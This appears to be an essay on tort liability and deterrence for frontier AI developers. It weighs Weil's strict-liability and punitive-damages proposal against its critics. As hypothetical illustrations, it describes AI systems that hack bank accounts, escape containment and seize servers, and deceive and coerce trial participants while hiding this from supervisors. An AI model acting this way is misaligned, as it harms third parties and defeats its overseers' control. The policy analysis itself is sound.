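# Does Liability Deter AI Developers Who Are Racing Each Other?

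## How liability is meant to deter, and what AI developers face now

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it and recover money. It covers car crashes, chemical leaks and faulty kettles, and it applies to new activities, such as building artificial intelligence (AI), without a legislature having to act first. The handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. When one of their systems injures somebody, tort law determines whether the company has to pay damages.

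Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Ex ante regulation, which can replace liability or work alongside it, sets rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as required tests, audits and safety standards. Its strictest form is licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Most countries use both liability and regulation for cars, drugs and aircraft. The right mix for frontier AI is disputed because developers are racing one another and the worst feared accidents would do more damage than any company could pay for.

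Much of the argument for liability depends on deterrence, because lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. In *Liability for Accidents*, an encyclopedia article on the economics of the subject, Shavell (2008) reports that, by several estimates, legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance compensates victims far more cheaply. If liability is worth its cost, that is largely because it makes people more careful beforehand.

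### The elements of a tort claim

Suppose a van driver reads a text message at the wheel and hits a cyclist. To win a negligence claim, the cyclist must show that the driver owed other road users a duty to take reasonable care, that he breached it by looking at his phone, that the breach caused the collision, which would not have happened if he had been watching the road, and that the cyclist suffered harm, such as a broken leg and lost wages. The court can then award damages, a sum of money for that harm. If any of the four elements is missing, the claim fails. For example, if the cyclist had swerved under the wheels so suddenly that no attentive driver could have stopped, the driver would still have been careless, but his carelessness would not have caused the injury.

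Strict liability removes the need to prove breach. A demolition firm whose explosives crack the walls of nearby houses must pay for the damage even if it took every sensible precaution. Courts apply this rule only to a short list of especially dangerous activities, and negligence remains the dominant form of liability.

Products liability is a specialised area of law for companies that sell or distribute defective products. If a kettle's handle comes off because of an assembly flaw and the owner is scalded, the owner can recover damages from the manufacturer without showing that anyone in the factory was careless. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes the field as a mix, with some rules close to negligence and large differences between American states, although people often call the whole field strict. For example, when the complaint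 is about a product's design rather than a flaw in one unit, many courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer one, which is close to asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

### What a company weighs

In the standard economic model, a company chooses how much to spend on care. Let x be that amount, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the size of the harm. The total expected cost to society is x + p(x)H. The best level of care, x\*, minimizes this sum. Another dollar of care reduces expected harm by more than a dollar until spending reaches x\*, and by less than a dollar after that.

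Under strict liability, the company pays H whenever an accident happens. Its own expected cost is then also x + p(x)H, so it chooses x\* out of self-interest, and the court only needs to know how much harm there was. Negligence leads to the same choice if courts set the required level of care at x\*. A company that spends less faces the full expected damages, and spending more gains it nothing because x\* already frees it from liability, so it spends x\*. But under negligence the court has to work out what x\* is and observe what the company did, which is hard when the technology is new and most of the expertise is inside the companies.

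Negligence differs in another way that matters for companies in a race, because courts mostly examine how carefully a company did something, not how much of it the company did. A careful developer is not liable for the accidents that still happen, whose expected cost is p(x\*)H, so it has no reason under this rule to count them when it decides how many models to build or how soon. Shavell notes that the same problem arises with anything courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development.

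No real company faces the whole of H. A more realistic version starts from what the company itself stands to lose. Call its own losses R: customers who leave, investors who sell, staff who quit. To these it adds the damages it expects to pay, and two things shrink those. One is q, the chance that a court or a settlement makes it pay at all, which falls below certainty because victims may never learn who harmed them or may be unable to prove it. The other is A, the company's assets, since a company whose debts exceed its assets is judgment-proof and the excess does not deter it. The company therefore minimises

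x + p(x)[R + q × min(H, A)],

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets.

R is likely to be largest where customers are the ones at risk. Customers who understand the danger pay less for a risky product or buy from somebody else, and in Shavell's analysis liability adds nothing if customers are perfectly informed. Third-party harm falls on people who are neither customers nor users of the developer, so they have no business to withdraw. For example, a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose model the attacker used.

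Liability's additional deterrence is the change it makes to a developer's choices beyond what the developer's other losses, R, already cause. In a hypothetical case, a $50m precaution would cut the chance of a $10bn harm from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it removes $100m of expected harm. But the company would lose only $3bn in reputation from the accident, so the precaution is worth 1% of that, or $30m, to the company, which skips it. If the company also faced a 50% chance of having to pay the $10bn in damages after an accident, and had the money to pay, the precaution would be worth another $50m to it. The total of $80m would exceed the precaution's cost, so the company would take it.

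Liability would have changed nothing if the reputational loss had been $6bn, because the precaution would have been worth $60m to the company even with no prospect of a lawsuit. It would also have changed nothing if the reputational loss had stayed at $3bn and the chance of paying damages had been only 10%. Liability would then have added $10m, bringing the precaution's value to $40m, which is still too little for the company to take it. In this example, the company takes the precaution only if it expects to lose at least $5bn per accident. Liability therefore changes the decision when the reputational loss is below $5bn and the expected damages are large enough to make up the difference. With a reputational loss of $3bn, the chance of paying must be at least 20%.

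Where q is low, courts can in principle raise the award to make up for it. If an injurer pays only one time in ten, damages of ten times the harm restore the right incentive, provided the injurer can pay them. This is one economic argument for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish or deter.

R and liability are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. The Yale legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites empirical work suggesting that bad publicity from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court. Negligence suits in particular give plaintiffs a reason to uncover internal documents and make them public. Some of a company's reputational loss may therefore occur only because someone could sue, and a fair estimate of additional deterrence would include it.

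### What American law exposes developers to

In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges make most of it case by case. It starts from the rule that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. People owe this duty to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, so someone can sue an AI company without having a contract with it.

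Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three cases in which they think a developer is plausibly liable for failing to take reasonable care. In the first, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the developer's containment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user asks a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. In the third, a developer releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he could not have built alone.

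Liability is least certain when a third party misuses an AI system. Courts tend not to hold a company liable for a third party's wrongdoing if it was unforeseeable, and they can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly. Developers' public warnings about misuse make it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen it. Still, courts in different states have disagreed about whether gun makers are liable for shootings, and they could disagree about AI in the same way.

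By 2026 the law was somewhat more developed but still unclear. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is conceivable, but judges are slow to add activities to that category. Whether an AI model is a product remains unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's harm to a teenager, a federal trial court in Florida held in 2025 that the chatbot was a product. The defendants later agreed to settle, so the ruling remains one trial judge's view. In California, where a court has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the company describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports more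 suits, including eight from state attorneys general in a single day in October 2026.

If OpenAI wins that point, it defeats claims that depend on ChatGPT being a product, which negligence claims do not. Even if OpenAI loses, products liability would not help the victims of some of the most worrying accidents, because it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan describes several accidents that this rule leaves out. A thief could steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from a badly guarded server. A developer could give an unreleased model to an outside tester without noticing that a criminal works there. A model that a company runs for its own purposes could escape its control, which he notes has already happened once and led to a break-in at another company. None of these involves a sale, so the victims would have to rely on negligence.

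Plaintiffs would then need to prove that the developer breached its duty of care, though the developer holds most of the evidence and much of the expertise. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges let a jury infer carelessness from a model's plain malfunction alone, as they already do for some other accidents. The proposal is not far-fetched, because courts have long relaxed the rules of proof for plaintiffs in a hard position, but developers cannot yet predict whether courts will adopt it.

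Negligence also has a gap, because its general duty concerns injury to people and damage to property, and it covers purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer has no claim under existing negligence doctrine. In the model, q is therefore zero for such a harm, however careless the developer was.

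Legislatures have begun to make limited changes to liability law. A California statute stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. California and New York have also passed safety statutes for frontier developers, and breaking one could help a plaintiff prove breach. A bipartisan group of U.S. senators has pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue AI agents, as reported in Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That proposal has not become law. Judges will have to decide much of the rest, which may take a while because most viable claims settle before judgment and the others can run for years.

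The European Union has gone further on products. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and requires no proof of fault, but it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and only individuals can claim (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

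### Race pressure, and three positions

So far, the cost of care has included only what a company spends on it, but for a frontier developer, care often takes time too. Race pressure is the gain from finishing before rivals, or the loss from finishing after them, that makes caution costly. Suppose the $50m precaution also delays a release by a few weeks, and the company expects to lose $40m of business to a competitor during the delay. The precaution now costs $90m, which is more than the $80m that reputation and liability together made it worth, so the company skips it again.

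The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of several market failures in AI. The report synthesizes research with guidance from more than 100 experts and makes no policy recommendations. According to the report, companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many AI harms fall on third parties. For example, the price of a product used to make sexual imagery without consent doesn't reflect the harm to victims. Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk or delays a model for more testing may fall behind less cautious rivals and lose market share. Governments may face a similar trade-off, since many now regard AI as economically and strategically important.

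Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which suggests that race pressure does not eliminate all caution, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well those measures work over the long run. They are also unsure whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the businesses that build on its model, and the users. In discussing competition, they describe a mechanism cautiously ("may face competitive disadvantages") and do not estimate its strength. Without at least a good estimate, we cannot tell whether damages could outweigh race pressure.

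People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what to do. Those who want liability to be the main instrument, most prominently the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, favor strict liability backed by punitive damages, so that a developer bears the cost of the risks it creates and has reason to reduce them. Others think liability is largely redundant because a company that would lose its customers, its reputation and possibly its existence in a catastrophe already has about as much reason to avoid one as any court could give it. A third group, including Ramakrishnan and his 2024 co-authors, would put regulation first and give lawsuits a supporting role. They argue that the state must make developers find and reduce the gravest dangers before anyone is hurt, because the threat of paying damages afterwards is too weak when the harm is more than any company could pay for.

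## The case for liability as the main instrument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for governing frontier AI mainly through liability. He thinks current tort law would leave developers free to ignore most catastrophic risk, so he proposes two changes. Developers would be strictly liable for harm their systems cause, and would also pay punitive damages for much worse harm that the same systems could have caused.

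Weil introduced the plan in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A revision, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review and still has strict liability and punitive damages in its subtitle. Weil also wants developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Harvard's announcement of his February 2026 talk (2026) includes all three measures.

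### Why make developers pay

Weil starts from third-party harm, which economists call an externality because it is not included in a model's price. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100bn from a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50bn. American regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10m, which puts eight billion lives at $80,000tn, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80bn. The company's owners would die too, but their own lives are a tiny part of that sum, so they could rationally take a gamble that is bad for everyone else.

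The usual remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, and governments often do this with a tax. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) compares AI with climate change to explain why he prefers lawsuits for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so it is easy to tax, but nobody can trace a flood to one car. Two AI models of the same size, however, can carry very different risks, depending on how their developers trained and tested them, so a tax on size would not reflect the risk. But when a model harms somebody, the victim can often identify the model and the company behind it.

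Harm is harder to trace to a developer when anyone can download the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it, but it has no such record when an attacker runs a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan points out that victims may then be unable to prove which model the attacker used, which gives a developer a perverse reason to choose open release even when it is more dangerous. A negligence rule at least makes the developer consider that a jury might call the open release careless. Under strict liability, carelessness is irrelevant, so only the difficulty of proof affects the choice.

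Weil's next premise is that developers understand their systems better than a regulator does. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so no agency can prescribe the steps. An agency can require established precautions, but it is poorly placed to make companies look for new ones. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for new precautions itself. It might also decide, in Weil's example, to wait six months for better tools to examine what happens inside a model.

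People who know more about the technology can still misjudge its danger. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that executives who dismiss extinction risk would also dismiss the prospect of paying for it. Weil agreed that this would be a fair criticism of liability alone. He relies on the insurance requirement to have someone more cautious assess the risk.

The last premise is that liability does not require anyone to settle in advance how dangerous a model is. A licensing authority has to decide that before the model's release, while experts disagree enormously about the answer. Under liability, a developer who is sure that its model is harmless can release it and expect to pay nothing, while one who is worried has a reason to hold back. If a released model injures people, a jury can look at how it failed.

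This is an advantage for ordinary compensation, where the jury only has to measure harm that has already happened. It is a smaller advantage for Weil's punitive damages, because the jury also has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a regulator must make it earlier, with less evidence, and must also work out which precautions would help. His system therefore postpones the dispute over how dangerous AI is until there is better evidence, but a court still has to settle it.

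### Negligence and the decision to release

Weil's main reason for wanting strict liability is that courts consider too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. If a man driving alone in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court will ask whether he was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether his trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether he could have taken a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. A victim could complain that a company skipped a safety measure its competitors use, but would struggle to argue that the company should have built a narrower scientific model, or no model at all.

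If he is right, negligence is weakest when companies are under the most pressure to race. A company that is afraid of falling behind may run all the customary tests and still train or release its next model too soon. Victims also struggle to prove negligence when nobody knows how to prevent a certain kind of failure, because they cannot name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil's July 2026 draft, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, argues that negligence doesn't apply in such cases.

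Strict liability avoids both problems because it depends only on whether the activity caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI with keeping a pet tiger, which courts already treat as abnormally dangerous because it is uncommon and remains highly risky however careful the owner is. He thinks training and deploying models with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals belongs in the same category, but he doubts judges will put any software there without prompting. A legislature could do so instead, and Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

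Ramakrishnan thinks Weil misdescribes negligence. In his view, releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can count as a failure to take care in developing models, and this description is more natural than calling it a choice about whether to engage in an activity at all. Even if a court saw it as that kind of choice, it could still find the developer negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

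Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to consider whether someone should have done something at all, as with driving. He attributes this partly to social norms. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, including those of unnecessary trips, but they have not accepted the release of AI systems whose dangerous behavior nobody can predict. Jurors also receive broad instructions about reasonable care, which do not mention the economists' distinction between how carefully a company acts and how much of an activity it does. A developer that told jurors it had released a dangerous model because it could find no way to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer tried that defense. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model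 thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions.

The Raine complaint also shows how a plaintiff can argue that rushing a launch was careless. It alleges that OpenAI moved up a launch to beat Google by a day and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. If a jury believed that, it could find negligence without deciding whether OpenAI should have built the model.

Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can cover the decision to release, at least in clear cases. Weil still has a point about less clear ones. Suppose a developer has done all the usual tests, and waiting another month would cost it $6m in profit but avoid $10m of expected harm to outsiders. Under strict liability it waits, provided it expects to pay for the harm in full. It waits under negligence only if it thinks a jury would probably find it careless to release a fully tested model a month too soon. Few plaintiffs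 could prove such carelessness, and many small decisions like this could make the race much faster.

Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability charges developers for harm without crediting them for benefits to outsiders. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps criminals break into hospitals, but it also helps hospitals repair their systems. A strictly liable developer might have to pay for the break-ins and would earn nothing from many of the attacks its model helped prevent, so it might withhold a model that did more good than harm. Under negligence, a court can consider those benefits. Weil would rather reward them separately, with grants, prizes or tax credits, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. But to set the right subsidy, the government would have to estimate the benefits of particular kinds of AI development,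 and Weil doubts that it can make similar estimates when it writes safety rules.

### Paying for the catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability does not deter uninsurable harm, which is harm so large that no insurer or court could compensate it, up to human extinction. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such harm when a smaller, compensable accident, called a warning shot, reveals it.

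Weil imagines a company that puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10m in total. A jury concludes that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, which is an expected loss of $2bn. Each participant would then receive $20m in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation. He has also suggested diverting part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

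The award should also be larger when the warning shot was less likely. Suppose a developer's models carry a 0.01% chance each year of a $100tn catastrophe, which is $10bn of expected harm a year. If a warning shot were certain every year, an award of $10bn would be enough. If the yearly chance is only 1%, the award must be $1tn, which is more than most companies' assets. Weil's clinical-trial example leaves out this adjustment. The $2bn award would give the right incentive if the company had known that the trial would go wrong and end in court. If the chance had been one in ten, the company would have expected to pay only $200m for a $2bn risk, and the award should have been $20bn.

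The general formula, which Weil gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets the punitive damages S for a single plaintiff:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the uninsurable harm that a reasonable person would have expected from the developer's decision. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm expected from the same decision. If C<sub>T</sub> is an estimate from before the accident, the formula adjusts for unlikely warning shots. For example, a 1% chance of a $10m accident is $100,000 of expected harm. If the accident happens, the victims' losses are a hundred times that, so their punitive damages total a hundred times N. But Weil also writes that C<sub>T</sub> is calculated by adding up the harm the system has actually done. The awards would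 then total only N, and a developer whose warning shots were unlikely would expect to pay too little.

The E terms measure how far precautions against a plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if measures that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average across all the compensable harms. Suppose N is $10bn, and a model deceives one group of people into joining a drug trial and overcharges another group through a billing error. The two groups lose the same amount, and the developer should have expected both losses. If E<sub>P</sub> is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the billing error, the average is 0.6, so the trial participants share about $8.3bn and the overcharged customers about $1.7bn. Companies try hardest to avoid the accidents that cost them most,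 so this weighting gives them most reason to prevent deception, which would also do more to prevent the catastrophe.

N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that experts go through the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to act on that capability. Adding up the results would give a minimum figure. The accident could help the experts decide what to examine, but they would have to estimate the danger as it looked when the developer made its decision.

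Estimates of the expected harm could vary enormously. For a $100tn catastrophe, the expected harm is $100m if an expert puts the chance at one in a million, and $1tn if an expert puts it at 1%. Weil is not very worried about inaccurate juries because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average, so awards that are too high and too low can cancel out. They cancel out only if juries are not biased in one direction, and nobody could check for such a bias because the catastrophe has not occurred.

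### Warning shots that never come

The plan also depends on warning shots, meaning small accidents that people can sue over before a catastrophe. Filan worried that there might be none, because an AI system might either behave well or be capable enough to do terrible things without being caught. Weil thinks there are plausible cases in between. A system might care only about finishing its current task and not mind being discovered afterwards, as in the clinical trial, or it might try to seize control of its servers and fail. The escaped model that led to a break-in at another company shows that such failures can come to light before a catastrophe, but one case is little evidence of how often they would.

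Punitive damages can deter developers who expect a warning shot, even if none occurs. If developers believed that a dangerous model would probably cause a smaller accident first, they might take so much care that the accident never happened and no court awarded anything. But if they are confident that there will be no warning shot, the threat of punitive damages won't deter them. Weil admits this, and says that other policies would have to deal with dangers that give no early warning.

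Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a company could train its model never to deceive trial participants without fixing whatever would make it dangerous if it had more power. Weil's formula is meant to discourage this. If the company prevents half of the small accidents but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, it pays less compensation, but its expected total punitive damages stay the same, divided among fewer victims. The company avoids punitive damages only if it eliminates the small accidents.

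In practice, a company could benefit sooner than that. If it cut the yearly chance of a warning shot from 1% to 0.1%, the award in the earlier example would have to rise from $1tn to $10tn. A company that could pay neither sum would lose everything in either case, but that loss would be a tenth as likely.

### What the courts would allow

American law does not currently permit punitive damages on this scale. A plaintiff normally has to prove malice or recklessness, which is much harder than proving ordinary negligence. That requirement makes no sense under a rule that ignores fault. Weil argues that it does not fit the economic purpose of punitive damages, but he does not expect courts to drop it. Courts did not adopt economists' older proposal to raise damages when injurers often escape paying.

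Wrongful death law is another obstacle. In almost every state, survivors can recover their own losses, but nobody can recover the value of the dead person's own life. Taken literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since there would be no survivors and no medical bills. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rule so literally, but he would still like legislatures to change it.

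A state legislature could remove both obstacles, but not the limits in the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145m on top of $1m in compensation and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit.

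Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples, and that a statute would answer part of the constitutional concern by warning companies what they might have to pay. Such a warning is a reasonable answer to the complaint that huge awards take defendants by surprise. It does much less to answer *Philip Morris*, because almost all of the harm Weil wants to charge for would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit.

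Even passing such a statute would be difficult. Weil acknowledges that when legislatures change tort law, they nearly always make it harder to sue. He hopes AI will be different if politicians become frightened enough to consider banning or pausing the most advanced models, because making companies pay for the harm they cause would then look moderate by comparison.

### Unpredictable juries and lost innovation

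The policy writer Dean Ball thinks America has already tried something like this and failed. Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025) describes how judges and scholars in the mid-20th century expanded manufacturers' liability in the hope of starting a "race to the top" on safety. Ball concedes that the evidence on how many lives this saved is mixed. In his account, the expansion drove vaccine makers out of the American market, led towns to remove diving boards from their swimming pools, and made child care very expensive to insure. He compares the system to a casino because most plaintiffs lose and a few win enormous sums.

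Ball's main example is Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper who was soaked in the weedkiller Roundup when a hose broke and later developed cancer. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289m, although the US Environmental Protection Agency considers the weedkiller unlikely to cause cancer. The case is less one-sided than Ball suggests, since the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified the active ingredient as a probable carcinogen in 2015. But appeals reduced the award to $21m, and a cut of more than 90% supports his point about unpredictability. Jurors in Weil's system would have a harder task than those in Johnson's case, because they would also have to put a price on something that had never happened.

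Ball worries most that liability would make companies give up useful work. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he points out that Covid vaccines and commercial rocket launches had legal protection from lawsuits, and that software has mostly escaped them too. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that differing state liability rules would be especially hard on small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answers that the federal moratorium on state AI rules that Frazier supports could leave AI with no effective rules. Weil also argues that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. That is true if courts measure harm and its causes reasonably well, but Ball's historical examples are mainly a warning that they may not.

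Ball would prefer AI companies and their business customers to divide the risk by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. Such contracts do not solve the problem Weil is addressing, because a stranger injured by an AI system has not signed one. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for third parties but accepts that they would probably not cover catastrophes.

He also has a more basic doubt about whether liability works against extreme risks. He thinks managers tend to ignore very large, unlikely losses rather than spend money on preventing them. If so, a larger penalty for a catastrophe will change little. Weil's punitive damages partly meet this objection, because they attach the cost to a smaller, more likely accident. In the earlier example, a 20% yearly chance of a warning shot would mean a charge of $50bn for each one, which managers would find hard to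 ignore. With a 1% chance, they would again face a remote and enormous loss.

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a version that leaves less to juries, which he called "foom liability," after a slang term for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. As Weil and Filan describe it on AXRP, a court would check for a list of features that could help an AI kill everyone, such as self-improvement, and multiply the damages for each one present. If, for illustration, each feature tripled the damages, a $10m accident with four of them would cost the developer $810m.

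A developer could predict that bill more easily than one based on a jury's estimate of extinction risk. Weil objects that the features are often matters of degree, so a jury would still have to use judgment, and that weighting the features equally is arbitrary. He would rather have juries roughly estimate the actual risk than calculate something only loosely related to it. But he would welcome a simpler formula that came close to his own, and a legislature could require juries to use one.

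Neither version makes a company pay for the pressure it puts on its rivals. In one of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model's weights and Chinese developers learn enough from it to move closer to the frontier. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that hurts people. The victims might be able to sue OpenAI, but no court would hold Meta liable. Weil therefore suggests that some direct regulation of open release may be necessary, and that governments may also need to relax antitrust law and coordinate internationally to slow the race.

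## The case that developers already have enough to lose

Weil's plan is worth adopting only if developers would otherwise take too little care, which some people doubt. A company whose product hurts customers can lose sales, investors and staff long before a court reaches a verdict, and if its product caused a large enough catastrophe, its leaders would die too. If the prospect of those losses already makes developers careful, lawsuits add legal bills but very little safety.

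### When customers and regulators are watching

In the best-known version of this argument, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that many widely sold consumer goods would be about as safe if injured customers could not sue the manufacturers, because customers who hear about a danger stop buying. In 1982, seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and its market share fell from 35% to 5%. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Safety can also win customers. Cirrus became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes partly because it gave them parachutes that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground.

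Manufacturers of cars, drugs and aircraft also have to satisfy regulators. Buyers and regulators together may lead manufacturers to take every precaution worth taking, in which case the threat of a lawsuit changes nothing. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of electronic stability control, which helps prevent cars from skidding. Many manufacturers installed it before American rules required it, apparently because buyers wanted it.

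If liability made products much safer, accidents should have fallen faster when lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s. Polinsky and Shavell review studies of three industries and find no sign of this. Makers of small aircraft spent $24m on claims and legal defense in 1976 and $210m in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly over that period than it had before. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, and the vaccine stayed the same. John Graham's statistical study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable benefit from liability.

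Polinsky and Shavell weigh this uncertain benefit against the high legal costs of lawsuits. Liability can even make people less safe. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 2008 study by Nelson and Drews, which found that strict liability raised the accident rate of small aircraft because it reduced sales of new planes and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that this evidence is far too thin to justify abolishing a whole body of law. They call the studies inconclusive and doubt that any area of law could prove its worth to the standard Polinsky and Shavell demand. They also think Polinsky and Shavell put too much faith in markets and in regulators, whose failings exasperate critics on both left and right. More fundamentally, they object that Polinsky and Shavell ignore the principle of justice that someone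 wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account.

That principle could justify liability even if it deterred nobody, so it doesn't settle whether liability deters. Goldberg and Zipursky's argument about the evidence has some merit, because regulation and technology were changing at the same time as liability, and a modest benefit could be invisible in national accident figures. Graham also examined five specific safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. He concluded that manufacturers would eventually have made each improvement without liability, but that liability may have made some of them happen sooner. An earlier repair is still a benefit, because people are injured while they wait for it.

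Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right that regulation and pressure from customers make liability unnecessary for cars and vaccines, frontier AI lacks comparable regulation. American carmakers answer to an agency that writes detailed safety standards and can investigate defects. Ramakrishnan describes the rules that apply to frontier models before release as "anemic." Without liability, the pressure on developers to make their models safe would therefore come mostly from customers.

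### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Customers give AI developers reasons to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from non-product accidents, which hurt other people. Trout recommends that governments make frontier developers buy insurance against catastrophes. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures AI products, could profit from such a rule, though he says it did not fund the research.

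One of his examples of a product problem is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Businesses are slow to trust an unreliable model with important financial work, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers from its rivals, and competition in this case encourages safety. Users can also compare models fairly easily, because researchers publish hallucination rates and reviewers complain about bad code.

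Some dangers are harder for customers to notice. Trout mentions chatbots that gradually reinforce a user's delusions, and businesses that cannot predict the effects of using a complicated model throughout their operations. Polinsky and Shavell accept that sales may hardly fall when harm is rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. Liability can therefore add to the deterrent effect of lost sales even when the victims are customers.

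A defender of the redundancy argument could reply that precautions for customers often protect strangers too. A bank does not want an AI agent that ignores instructions, and the training that makes the agent obey the bank may also stop it from attacking somebody else's network. Many precautions probably do protect both groups, but customers gain little from some others and have little reason to pay for them. An example is spending months checking whether criminals could use a model to make a biological weapon. Some precautions even make the product worse for honest customers. A security company that tests its clients' defenses, for example, might leave a developer whose model refuses to write attack code.

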